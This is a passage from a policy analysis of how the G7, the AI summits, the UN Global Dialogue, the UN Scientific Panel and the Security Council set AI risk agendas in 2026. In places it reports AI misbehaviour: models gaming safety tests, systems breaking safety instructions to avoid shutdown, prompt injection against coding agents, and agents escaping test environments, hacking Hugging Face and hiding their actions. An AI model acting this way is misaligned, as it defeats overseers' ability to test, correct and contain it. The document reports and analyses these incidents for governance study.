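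The leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June and adopted nine declarations. Of these, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) deals most fully with AI. It covers harmful content, designs that encourage compulsive use, chatbots, sexual deepfakes and online recruitment by criminals and extremists. The leaders wanted chatbots to have default safety settings, parental controls and age checks. They told their ministers to meet regularly and to assess progress by the end of the year.

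Frontier AI received one paragraph, in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks further, including those for banks, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, made up of specialists from financial authorities, to share more information. By putting these requests in an economic statement, the leaders assigned frontier AI mainly to officials who deal with financial stability. Finance ministers followed up with plans to rehearse their response to AI risks in tabletop exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

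The leaders gave the Hiroshima Process no new instructions, and none of their texts mentioned it, as Tanner and colleagues point out. But the G7's digital ministers had praised it less than three weeks earlier and used it again in October, so the omission does not mean that the G7 had abandoned it.

Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) attributes the choice of subjects largely to the United States. On this account, France left out topics, including climate change and broad digital governance, on which Washington would not engage or would take a position the others could not accept. As a result, the leaders did not address the need for stronger public controls on AI development. This looks like the anticipated reactions that Bachrach and Baratz described, since the United States had no need to block a declaration on AI controls if France never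 proposed one. Chatham House infers France's motives from the programme, but Herrero's account of the ministers' talks suggests the same motives.

American objections affected the guest list too. France invited Kenya instead of South Africa after President Trump threatened to stay away if South Africa attended. The five guests (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) could send officials to the preparatory meetings, and France issued nine separate texts, which let them choose which to support. All five backed the text on minors. Only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea backed the text that included a paragraph on frontier AI. Most of that text concerns trade, energy and economic imbalances, so Brazil and India may have had reasons unrelated to AI for not backing it.

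Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, found that digital subjects made up a smaller share of the leaders' commitments than the 47% they reached in 2025. He argues that the substance made up for this. His argument depends on counting the discussions as well as the texts, because much of the AI business took place at a working lunch on the last day.

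About a dozen technology executives attended. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of Mistral AI, Cohere and Salesforce, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that, apart from child safety, the AI discussions at Évian centred on supply chain security, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that, according to one person familiar with the lunch, Amodei had urged cooperation on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence, and a chip trade that excluded China.

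Access to advanced models was the other pressing subject. The week before, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, which President Macron called a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday. Bitter adds that Anthropic responded by switching off two models worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes how Macron then used the talks to explore ways for "trusted partners" abroad to get access to the most advanced models. Developing countries are usually the ones that complain about dependence on foreign technology, but this time it troubled some of the world's richest countries, which could raise it within days because they were already at the talks.

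The executives also discussed a forum in which democracies would set safety standards under American leadership. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that such standards could help other countries keep access to frontier models. At a press conference, French President Emmanuel Macron described a similar platform for democracies and said that better regulation of frontier models was the challenge ahead (Macron, 2026). The dangers he mentioned were authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. He did not mention models escaping human control.

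Campaigners suspected that the companies had too much influence. The 5Rights Foundation's *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable* welcomed the call for products that are safe by design, but saw the industry's "fingerprints" in the emphasis on digital literacy, parental controls and removing content after the fact. The text does rely heavily on such measures. But the lunch can hardly have caused this, because it took place on the day the leaders published the text, when negotiators had presumably finished most of it. If companies shaped the wording, they probably did so earlier.

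### Loss of control reaches the G7

By autumn the G7's agenda had changed again. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea of a "technology stability board" with his counterparts, which would evaluate models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on frontier AI. According to 春夏冬, the statement divides the risks into two groups. One covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The other covers malicious use for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

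The seven countries and the presidency were the same as in May, so neither can explain why loss of control was now on the list. Public alarm about AI had grown over the summer, and the type of document had also changed. All the ministers had to accept the wording of the May declaration, whereas the October text was a chair's statement, which usually gives the chair more freedom. It is hard to say how much each change contributed.

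As a follow-up, the ministers considered setting up a high-level group to connect the G7's digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy work, but did not decide to create it.

At the meeting, the five countries that had been guests at Évian joined the discussion of child safety, including how chatbots affect children, but only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the discussion of frontier AI. The five guests therefore had no part in discussing whether frontier models might escape control or help someone build a weapon. 春夏冬 reports that the ministers stressed the G7's "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of these models.

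### Bletchley and the meaning of "safety"

The British government invited about 30 countries to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It begins with the benefits of AI and concerns such as human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, followed by a warning that "frontier" models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or problems of control. The signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

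Britain's aims strongly influenced this agenda. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted the country to lead on AI safety and used the summit to launch a national AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In a paper published beforehand, the organisers limited the summit to misuse and loss of control of frontier AI. They said they did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or job losses from automation, but thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This division of labour was reasonable in principle, since the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on many of those harms. But it depended on the other forums receiving comparable political attention, and few of them could bring heads of government and technology executives together for two days.

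Critics thought that the summit's definition of "safety" depended on who had been invited. In an open letter published just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Sunak that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The signatories argued that these people were already in danger of losing a job or being misjudged for a loan because of an algorithm. With few of them at the summit, the discussion was likely to favour the risks that concerned governments and AI companies.

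The definition of safety probably shaped the guest list at least as much as the reverse, because the British government, which controlled both, had published its focus on frontier AI weeks before the guests met. A weaker version of the critics' argument still holds, since the people who objected to the definition had little chance to change it from outside.

Even a powerful guest could challenge the summit's agenda more easily from outside the meeting. On the first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in a speech at the American embassy in London that present harms could also be "existential" for the people who suffer them. One of her examples was an older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

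In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) credits the declaration with giving governments a shared vocabulary for frontier risk. Its most lasting product was a scientific review of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the governments at Bletchley agreed to support. An interim version appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

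The report covers a broader range of risks than the meeting that commissioned it. It groups them into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the systemic risks include labour market disruption, one of the subjects Britain had set aside. The series of reports also kept drawing governments' attention to frontier risk when later hosts preferred to discuss other subjects.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

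South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21–22 May 2024. South Korea added innovation and inclusiveness to the theme of safety. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement by ministers. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

The ministers at Seoul were more specific about frontier risk than the Bletchley signatories had been, even though the summit's theme was wider. They described models that could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Oweke considers the main achievement to be an agreement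 to build a network of AI safety institutes from ten countries and the EU. Seoul is therefore evidence that adding subjects does not always push frontier risk aside, though most of the participants had also been at Bletchley and Britain was still a host.

The agenda changed at the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, which France co-chaired with India and called the AI Action Summit. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 participants from 30 countries at Bletchley, and that 62 countries endorsed the final statement. The statement's priorities include narrower digital divides, open and trustworthy AI, less concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, and sustainability. Safety has one short paragraph, in which the countries commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise further work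 on transparency and information integrity.

France also wanted to attract investment. Macron announced private commitments of about €109 billion for AI in France, and Oweke describes the whole summit as a turn from safety towards investment and adoption. The larger attendance may also help explain this turn, since many of the new participants cared more about access than about frontier risk. But France chose the name, the themes and the guests, so it is unclear from this summit what the same 100 countries would have discussed under a host with other aims.

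The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. To satisfy both governments, the host would have had to write a very different statement or cut most of it.

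India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. According to Oweke, India wanted to put the Global South at the centre of AI governance. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills, inclusion, access to computing power and other resources, and the use of AI for economic development. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The follow-up was mainly voluntary projects for sharing tools, knowledge and examples of useful applications.

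Companies' promises at the summits also changed. In Seoul, they agreed to set limits on dangerous capabilities. In New Delhi, leading developers agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. The testing promise also concerns safety, because a model that is safe in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili, but this kind of safety had received little attention at Bletchley.

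| Summit | Host | Endorsing the main text | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Frontier risk, innovation and inclusiveness |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 62 countries | Investment, access, jobs and sustainability |
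| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | About 90 countries and organisations | Development, skills and access to AI |

The number of endorsements rose as frontier risk became less prominent. Between Seoul and Paris, the hosts' aims also changed, and the United States had a new government that disliked the language of safety. Four summits are too few to reliably separate the effects of these changes from the effect of meeting size.

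### Geneva and the return of frontier risk

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Oweke saw early signs that the summit would return to safety and security. The theme gives little indication of the agenda, since the OECD has used "trust" to cover everything from privacy to shutting down faulty systems. The Swiss organisers can still decide how much of the programme to devote to frontier models. Japan also hopes to host a summit soon, so the agenda may change again.

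France has already changed its own emphasis. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it won the support of 62 countries for a statement with one short paragraph on safety. On 9 November 2026, it signed a new declaration on frontier models with five other governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and several civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives particular attention to misuse for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and to growing autonomy and misaligned models, including loss of control. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, but more governments can still join.

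## Risk agendas in the United Nations

Diplomats at the UN General Assembly usually start from wording that governments have already accepted, so the Assembly's subjects change more slowly than those of the AI summits, where a new host can change the subject within a year. Much of the programme of the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, comes from two resolutions that the Assembly adopted in 2024.

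### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States led the first of these resolutions, in March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The resolution treats "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a means of sustainable development. Its list of dangers includes wider digital divides, discrimination and violations of privacy, and ends with accidents and threats from malicious actors.

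China led the second resolution, on capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted that July with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It encourages richer countries to share knowledge and technology and calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China had an interest in such an environment because American export controls restricted its access to advanced chips.

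The Assembly did not have to choose between the two subjects, because it can pass as many resolutions as its members will support. Neither resolution dealt separately with the most capable models, although both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risk a few months earlier.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. It covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data as well as AI, and it committed governments to creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 set out the details in August 2025 and gave the Dialogue seven topics: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity gaps; the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI; compatibility between different approaches to governance; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source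 software, data and models. The first two were also the subjects of the American and Chinese resolutions. The list does not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, though a delegate could raise either under safety or human oversight.

The Dialogue's mandate is limited to non-military AI, so it excludes autonomous weapons. The Assembly discusses military uses separately in its committee on disarmament and international security. The mandate still covers many security threats that involve civilian AI, such as a criminal using a commercial model to attack a hospital's computers. Although autonomous weapons were outside the mandate, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on them when he opened the session in Geneva.

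The Global Network Initiative found that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Dialogue. The mandate can explain why warfare was missing, but surveillance by police and other civilian agencies clearly falls under human rights. Many of the governments present use such surveillance systems themselves, so they presumably did not want to raise the subject.

### What the consultation measured

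The organisers spent the first half of 2026 consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues presented this difference as a split and asked participants at a policy meeting how global forums should prioritise the two aims.

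The questionnaire supports a weaker conclusion. Its wording appears in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission by the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition. Respondents could select up to four of the resolution's seven topics as "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", but the question did not ask them to rank their choices. "First" therefore presumably means that more members of a group selected that topic than any other.

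On such a measure, two groups can have different first choices even when their overall support for each option is similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of 100 governments select capacity-building and 88 select safety, while 88 of 100 companies select safety and 86 select capacity-building. Governments would rank capacity-building first and companies would rank safety first, although large majorities of both groups selected both. ITU gives no counts for each group, so the real gap could be this narrow or much wider.

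The wording may also have steered governments towards capacity-building. The phrase "active engagement by your entity" encourages respondents to choose the topics they expect to work on, which may not be the ones that worry them most. A ministry that cannot test advanced models could worry about them and still leave safety to others.

The respondents were not a representative sample either. According to the Global Network Initiative, civil society sent the largest share of submissions, and more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. The UN separated the results by group, which keeps the many civil society responses from obscuring those of governments. But ITU does not report how many governments replied, or whether every submission counted equally.

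A clear majority for safety would not mean that a majority wanted to focus on frontier risk. A research centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative jointly asked the Dialogue to move beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological threats (CCG and GNI, 2026). They wanted it to prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy, and to consider the exploitation of workers who label training data. Their submission presumably counts as support for safety, even though they wanted less emphasis on frontier risk.

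The consultation also gave clubs a way to influence the UN. The OECD completed the same form and recommended its own data on AI research, investment, jobs and incidents, arguing that policymakers could use them to decide which issues global efforts should focus on (OECD, 2026). The OECD has no vote in the General Assembly, but few poorer governments could produce comparable figures.

### Two days in Geneva

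The co-chairs' summary, as CADE reports, lists 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers. The UN's website gives the same number of countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, but the co-chairs' count is safer because they ran the meeting. A White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues, although the Global Network Initiative wrote of the "absence" of the United States.

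The co-chairs combined the resolution's seven topics into four themes, each with its own plenary session: opportunities and implications; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights, including human oversight. The United Nations planned for each thematic discussion to have one chair from a government and one from outside government, so companies and civil society groups might help run the sessions.

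The new order moved safety from first place to third. The Global Network Initiative thought that putting opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights reflected an assumption that more AI is desirable in itself. The change fits that interpretation, but a theme's position in the programme matters less when every theme has a plenary. The co-chairs also had to keep the support of all the member states, and opening with opportunities was unlikely to offend anyone.

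In his speech, Guterres added proposals of his own, none of which addressed frontier risk. He wanted a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030.

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

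1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them requires sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children from harm.
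4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

Comparing these areas with the original mandate shows which topics became less prominent along the way.

| Topic in resolution 79/325 | Theme in Geneva | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | None of its own |
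| Capacity gaps | Bridging AI divides | Gaps in infrastructure and skills |
| Social, economic and other implications | Opportunities and implications | Promise for development |
| Compatible approaches to governance | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | International cooperation |
| Human rights | Human rights | Human rights and children |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights | None of its own |
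| Open-source software, data and models | Bridging AI divides | Gaps in infrastructure and skills, in part |

A delegate would most naturally raise loss of control under the two topics that have no area of their own. Delegates did touch on the subject. The Global Network Initiative heard them acknowledge that AI's capabilities were improving faster than methods of managing its risks. But the co-chairs were looking for convergence, so a topic qualified only if few delegations objected to it. That has some of the effect of a veto, even when no delegation can block the text.

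Protecting children passes this test easily. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that child protection stood out among the summary's recurring themes, and the G7 leaders had made it their main AI subject at Évian three weeks before the Dialogue. The invented forum of twelve states also settled on child safety because nobody objected. In the real forums, evidence of harm was another reason. The preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented in Geneva cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

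Groups outside government produced longer and more specific lists. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes demands for collective privacy, community control of data, and curbs on manipulative design, especially in education. FES Geneva, the local office of a German political foundation, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted experts to discuss a possible global compact on extreme AI risks. The experts considered a study of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, which found some common ground on testing frontier models before release. Countries at very different levels of development could therefore conceivably agree on frontier risk, though experts can agree on such things more easily than governments.

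The next session will be a harder test. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs as admitting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and reach "common understandings" on priority areas. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

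Governments will have to accept that wording themselves, so a mention of frontier risk there would carry more weight than one in the co-chairs' summary. But objections from a few states could reduce it to another reference to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Follow-up is also uncertain because the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, as participants pointed out at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised.

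### What the Scientific Panel found

The strongest warnings within the UN about frontier risk have come from scientists. The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, written in about six weeks with data up to May. Of its eight main findings, two are mainly about whether people can measure and control advanced systems, four are about how unevenly countries can build, influence and benefit from AI, and the last two cover human rights and the spread of false information. Frontier risk is a large part of the Panel's agenda but does not dominate it.

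The finding on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, describes how people could lose control of them. Companies are giving agents more freedom to act, and no method guarantees that an agent will follow its instructions. Tests may miss dangerous agents because some models can recognise a test and produce misleading results. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which could speed up progress and leave less time to solve these problems.

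Outsiders have few ways to check how safe AI models are. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

On misuse, the Panel warns that advanced models may help novices commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. The same ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Attackers have also got popular coding agents to run harmful commands, as often as 84% of the time, by planting instructions in documents or code that the agents consult.

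The Panel may contribute most usefully to the debate between capacity-building and safety by showing how much the two overlap. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local forms of abuse, such as mobile payment scams in East Africa. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Training a country's own evaluators would therefore be both capacity-building and a safety measure, and a government that selected capacity-building in the consultation may have been asking for some safety work too.

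The report is less careful when it states that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", because the count left out UN texts.

Consensus affects scientists' agendas as well as diplomats'. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that forty people had to agree, so the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The report's disclaimer describes a slightly looser standard, in which members broadly agree but are not each expected to endorse every point.

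Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, the review that governments agreed to support at Bletchley. The participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues thought that the two reports had helped different forums converge on similar risks. The reports are not fully independent, however, so their agreement on loss of control is weaker evidence than it would be if the two projects had nobody in common. The UN Panel's members come from every region and are appointed by the General Assembly, which makes concern about loss of control harder to dismiss as a Western one.

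### Evidence without recommendations

Reporters at the launch asked what governments should do about the concentration of computing power, and whether an international body should examine models before their release. The co-chairs declined to answer either question. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, and that this was why the UN had split the work between the Panel and the Dialogue. Ressa thought this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

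The Panel's mandate rules out such advice anyway. The drawback of this arrangement is that nobody has to turn a finding into a proposal. If the Panel shows that safety tests are unreliable and no government at the Dialogue proposes better ones, the subject will have been on the agenda without leading to any action.

A government could easily read some of the Panel's evidence as advice. The Panel writes that agentic AI "demands action", that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of agents, and that coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. But it avoids choosing between specific policies or institutions, the choices on which governments disagree most.

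The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can still influence the agenda by choosing which subjects to cover. In August, Tanner and colleagues listed three forthcoming briefs, on the environment, child safety, and whether governance instruments work. But the Panel's first brief, published on 21 September, was on a different subject. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

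The Panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the system's developers did not intend), the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system outside a laboratory.

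The Panel drew two lessons. The obvious one was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. The more serious one was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Better security measures would help with the first problem, but might fail against an agent that understands them and plans around them. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not accept uncertainty about the future as a reason to expect AI systems to stay controllable.

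*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to this emphasis. It argues that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and so neglected an established remedy, corporate liability. It also questions the choice of this incident and the Panel's transparency. The press release partly answers these objections, because it acknowledges the security failures and points to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But the Panel does rank misalignment as the more serious concern.

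This disagreement affects which institutions would handle the problem. If the main cause was negligence, the case for international action is weaker, because national courts and regulators already have tools to deal with it. If ordinary training can produce agents that evade safeguards, every country connected to the internet has a stake in how a few companies train their models. Both explanations can be true, since a careless company can also have a misaligned model. The Panel leaned towards the second explanation, which strengthens the case for international action, when it suggested that safety might be becoming a question of "collective security" as well as of how companies govern themselves. The Security Council, which is responsible for collective security, met on the subject two days later.

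### Frontier risk at the Security Council

The UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for international peace and security, so the Dialogue's limit to non-military AI does not apply there. Four countries have called Council meetings on AI while holding its presidency. Britain, the United States and South Korea called broad meetings in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025 respectively. France's meeting, on 23 September 2026, concentrated on the dangers of frontier models, including loss of human control. Britain, South Korea and France have also hosted AI summits, so the countries that shaped the summits' agendas have had a large part in bringing AI to the Council.

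France had to show why the Council should be concerned with a technology that private companies mostly build for civilian customers. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is a strong argument for discussing misuse, because the Council has dealt with the spread of dangerous weapons for decades. It applies less to agents that escape control with no hostile person behind them. The Panel's brief helped make the case for discussing that risk by warning that a local failure could cross borders.

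Events around the meeting made the subject hard to avoid. That day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. In the preceding weeks, technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had publicly warned about increasingly capable systems, and the industry was divided over whether to slow down. Bengio, whose Panel had just published its brief, attended the meeting.

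The Council's rules make it much easier to discuss a risk than to act on it. Adding an item to the agenda is a procedural matter, which needs nine of the 15 votes and which no permanent member can veto. A binding decision also needs nine votes, but any permanent member can veto it. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, are both permanent members, and at the meeting they took opposite positions on the UN's role in governing AI. France could therefore put frontier risk on the agenda without the support of either, but a binding measure could pass only if neither vetoed it.

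A majority in the General Assembly could pass a resolution on frontier models over the objections of both countries, though it would not bind them. The Assembly also gives a vote to the 178 states without a seat on the Security Council. Those states may speak at the Council if invited, but they cannot vote on its agenda or decisions.

The Council's mandate also narrows its risk agenda. A government can easily present a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen as a threat to international peace, but it would have a harder time making that case for a shortage of computing power or a chatbot that works badly in Swahili. The subjects that France brought to the Council in September were therefore similar to those of the G7 digital ministers in October, and very different from the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue had published two weeks before.

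## Whether the forum, its members or events set the agenda

The timing of events, and not only the choice of forum, may explain why the Global Dialogue and the Security Council had such different agendas in 2026. The Dialogue closed on 7 July, two days before OpenAI's agents began the break-in at Hugging Face that helped to bring frontier risk before the Council. A Dialogue held in late September, with the same members and rules, might have spent much more time on loss of control.

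Even if every forum met on the same day, a match between a forum and its agenda would not show that the forum set the agenda, because governments pick forums that suit the priorities they already hold. In an invented example, governments want to raise ten concerns about frontier risk and ten about the AI divide. Sponsors take eight of the frontier concerns to a club and eight of the AI divide concerns to the UN, and the rest go to the other forum. If both forums accept every concern, frontier risk will make up 80% of the club's agenda and 20% of the UN's.

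Now suppose the club's host removes one of the two AI divide concerns. Frontier risk rises to eight of nine items, or 89%. The gap between the two published agendas would then be 69 percentage points, but the host's decision would account for only nine of those points.

The other 60 points may still depend partly on the rules. A government might avoid the UN because it expects other states to weaken its proposal there, in which case the UN's rules have affected the agenda without anyone applying them. Distinguishing three versions of the claim that the choice of forum settles the agenda helps separate these possibilities.

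| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The forum determines the agenda | Membership, mandate and rules fix the dominant risks in advance | A forum changes its dominant risk while its rules stay the same |
| The forum tilts the agenda | The rules favour some risks, but a determined government or a major event can outweigh them | The same concern, raised at the same time, fares equally well everywhere |
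| The forum merely reflects its members | The agenda passes on priorities that governments already hold | Governments with unchanged priorities discuss different risks in different forums |

### France in two forums

France chaired the G7 in June 2026, when the group's leaders made child safety their main AI subject, and the Security Council in September, when the Council discussed loss of control. Comparing the same government in two forums removes part of the selection problem, because many of its interests stay the same. If nothing else had changed in those three months, the contrast would be good evidence that the forum affects the agenda.

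French priorities did change, first outside both forums. On 27 August the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told a meeting of French business leaders that AI needed a "discipline", according to Agerpres' *Trebuie să stabilim o 'disciplină a AI', îndeamnă ministrul francez de externe* (2026). He wanted models to be evaluated before deployment and monitored afterwards, incidents to be reported, and states to share information. He cited recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models. The day before, independent investigators had reported that nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face without human intervention.

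Barrot later gave these incidents as the reason for the Council meeting. In the article *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), he wrote that they had happened even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure, and that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. As a minister, he has an interest in presenting his own initiative as a response to danger, but the August speech supports his account, because he made similar demands in it almost four weeks before the Council met.

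After ignoring loss of control in June, the G7 took it up in October, still under France's presidency. Governments therefore did not need the Council's rules to discuss it, and the summer's events probably explain more of the contrast between June and September than the move from a club to a UN body does.

The rules may still have affected France's approach. On 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Lecourrier.vn, *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine*, 2026). The same day, a French diplomatic source told journalists that governments needed to discuss AI as a possible existential threat. Unlike the leaders' texts at Évian, neither the briefing in New York nor the G7 chair's statement in October needed American agreement. Both gave France more room to raise a risk that Washington played down, and the chair's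 statement was available within the G7.

The comparison also uses the texts from one meeting and the speeches from another. At Évian the leaders discussed subjects that were not in the texts they signed, notably access to advanced American models, which would let G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. G7 leaders were therefore already discussing frontier AI before the break-in, though mainly as something that members other than the United States wanted to use.

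The Évian lunch and the Council meeting also shared two speakers, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. At the lunch, Amodei reportedly urged cooperation on bioterrorism and a chip trade without China. At the Council, where China has a permanent seat, he proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also named misuse and loss of control as the two major risks. Biological weapons came up both times, but in New York he wanted a much larger group of countries to cooperate against them. The evidence is thin because the account of the lunch is second-hand, but it suggests that a forum's membership may affect which remedies are proposed more than which risks are raised.

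### One forum under different chairs

The AI summits' priorities changed as their hosts changed, which counts against the claim that a forum determines its agenda. A defender of that claim could reply that each summit is really a new forum, because each host picks new guests and a new theme. But if the host can redesign the forum every time, saying that the forum determined the agenda means little more than saying that the host did.

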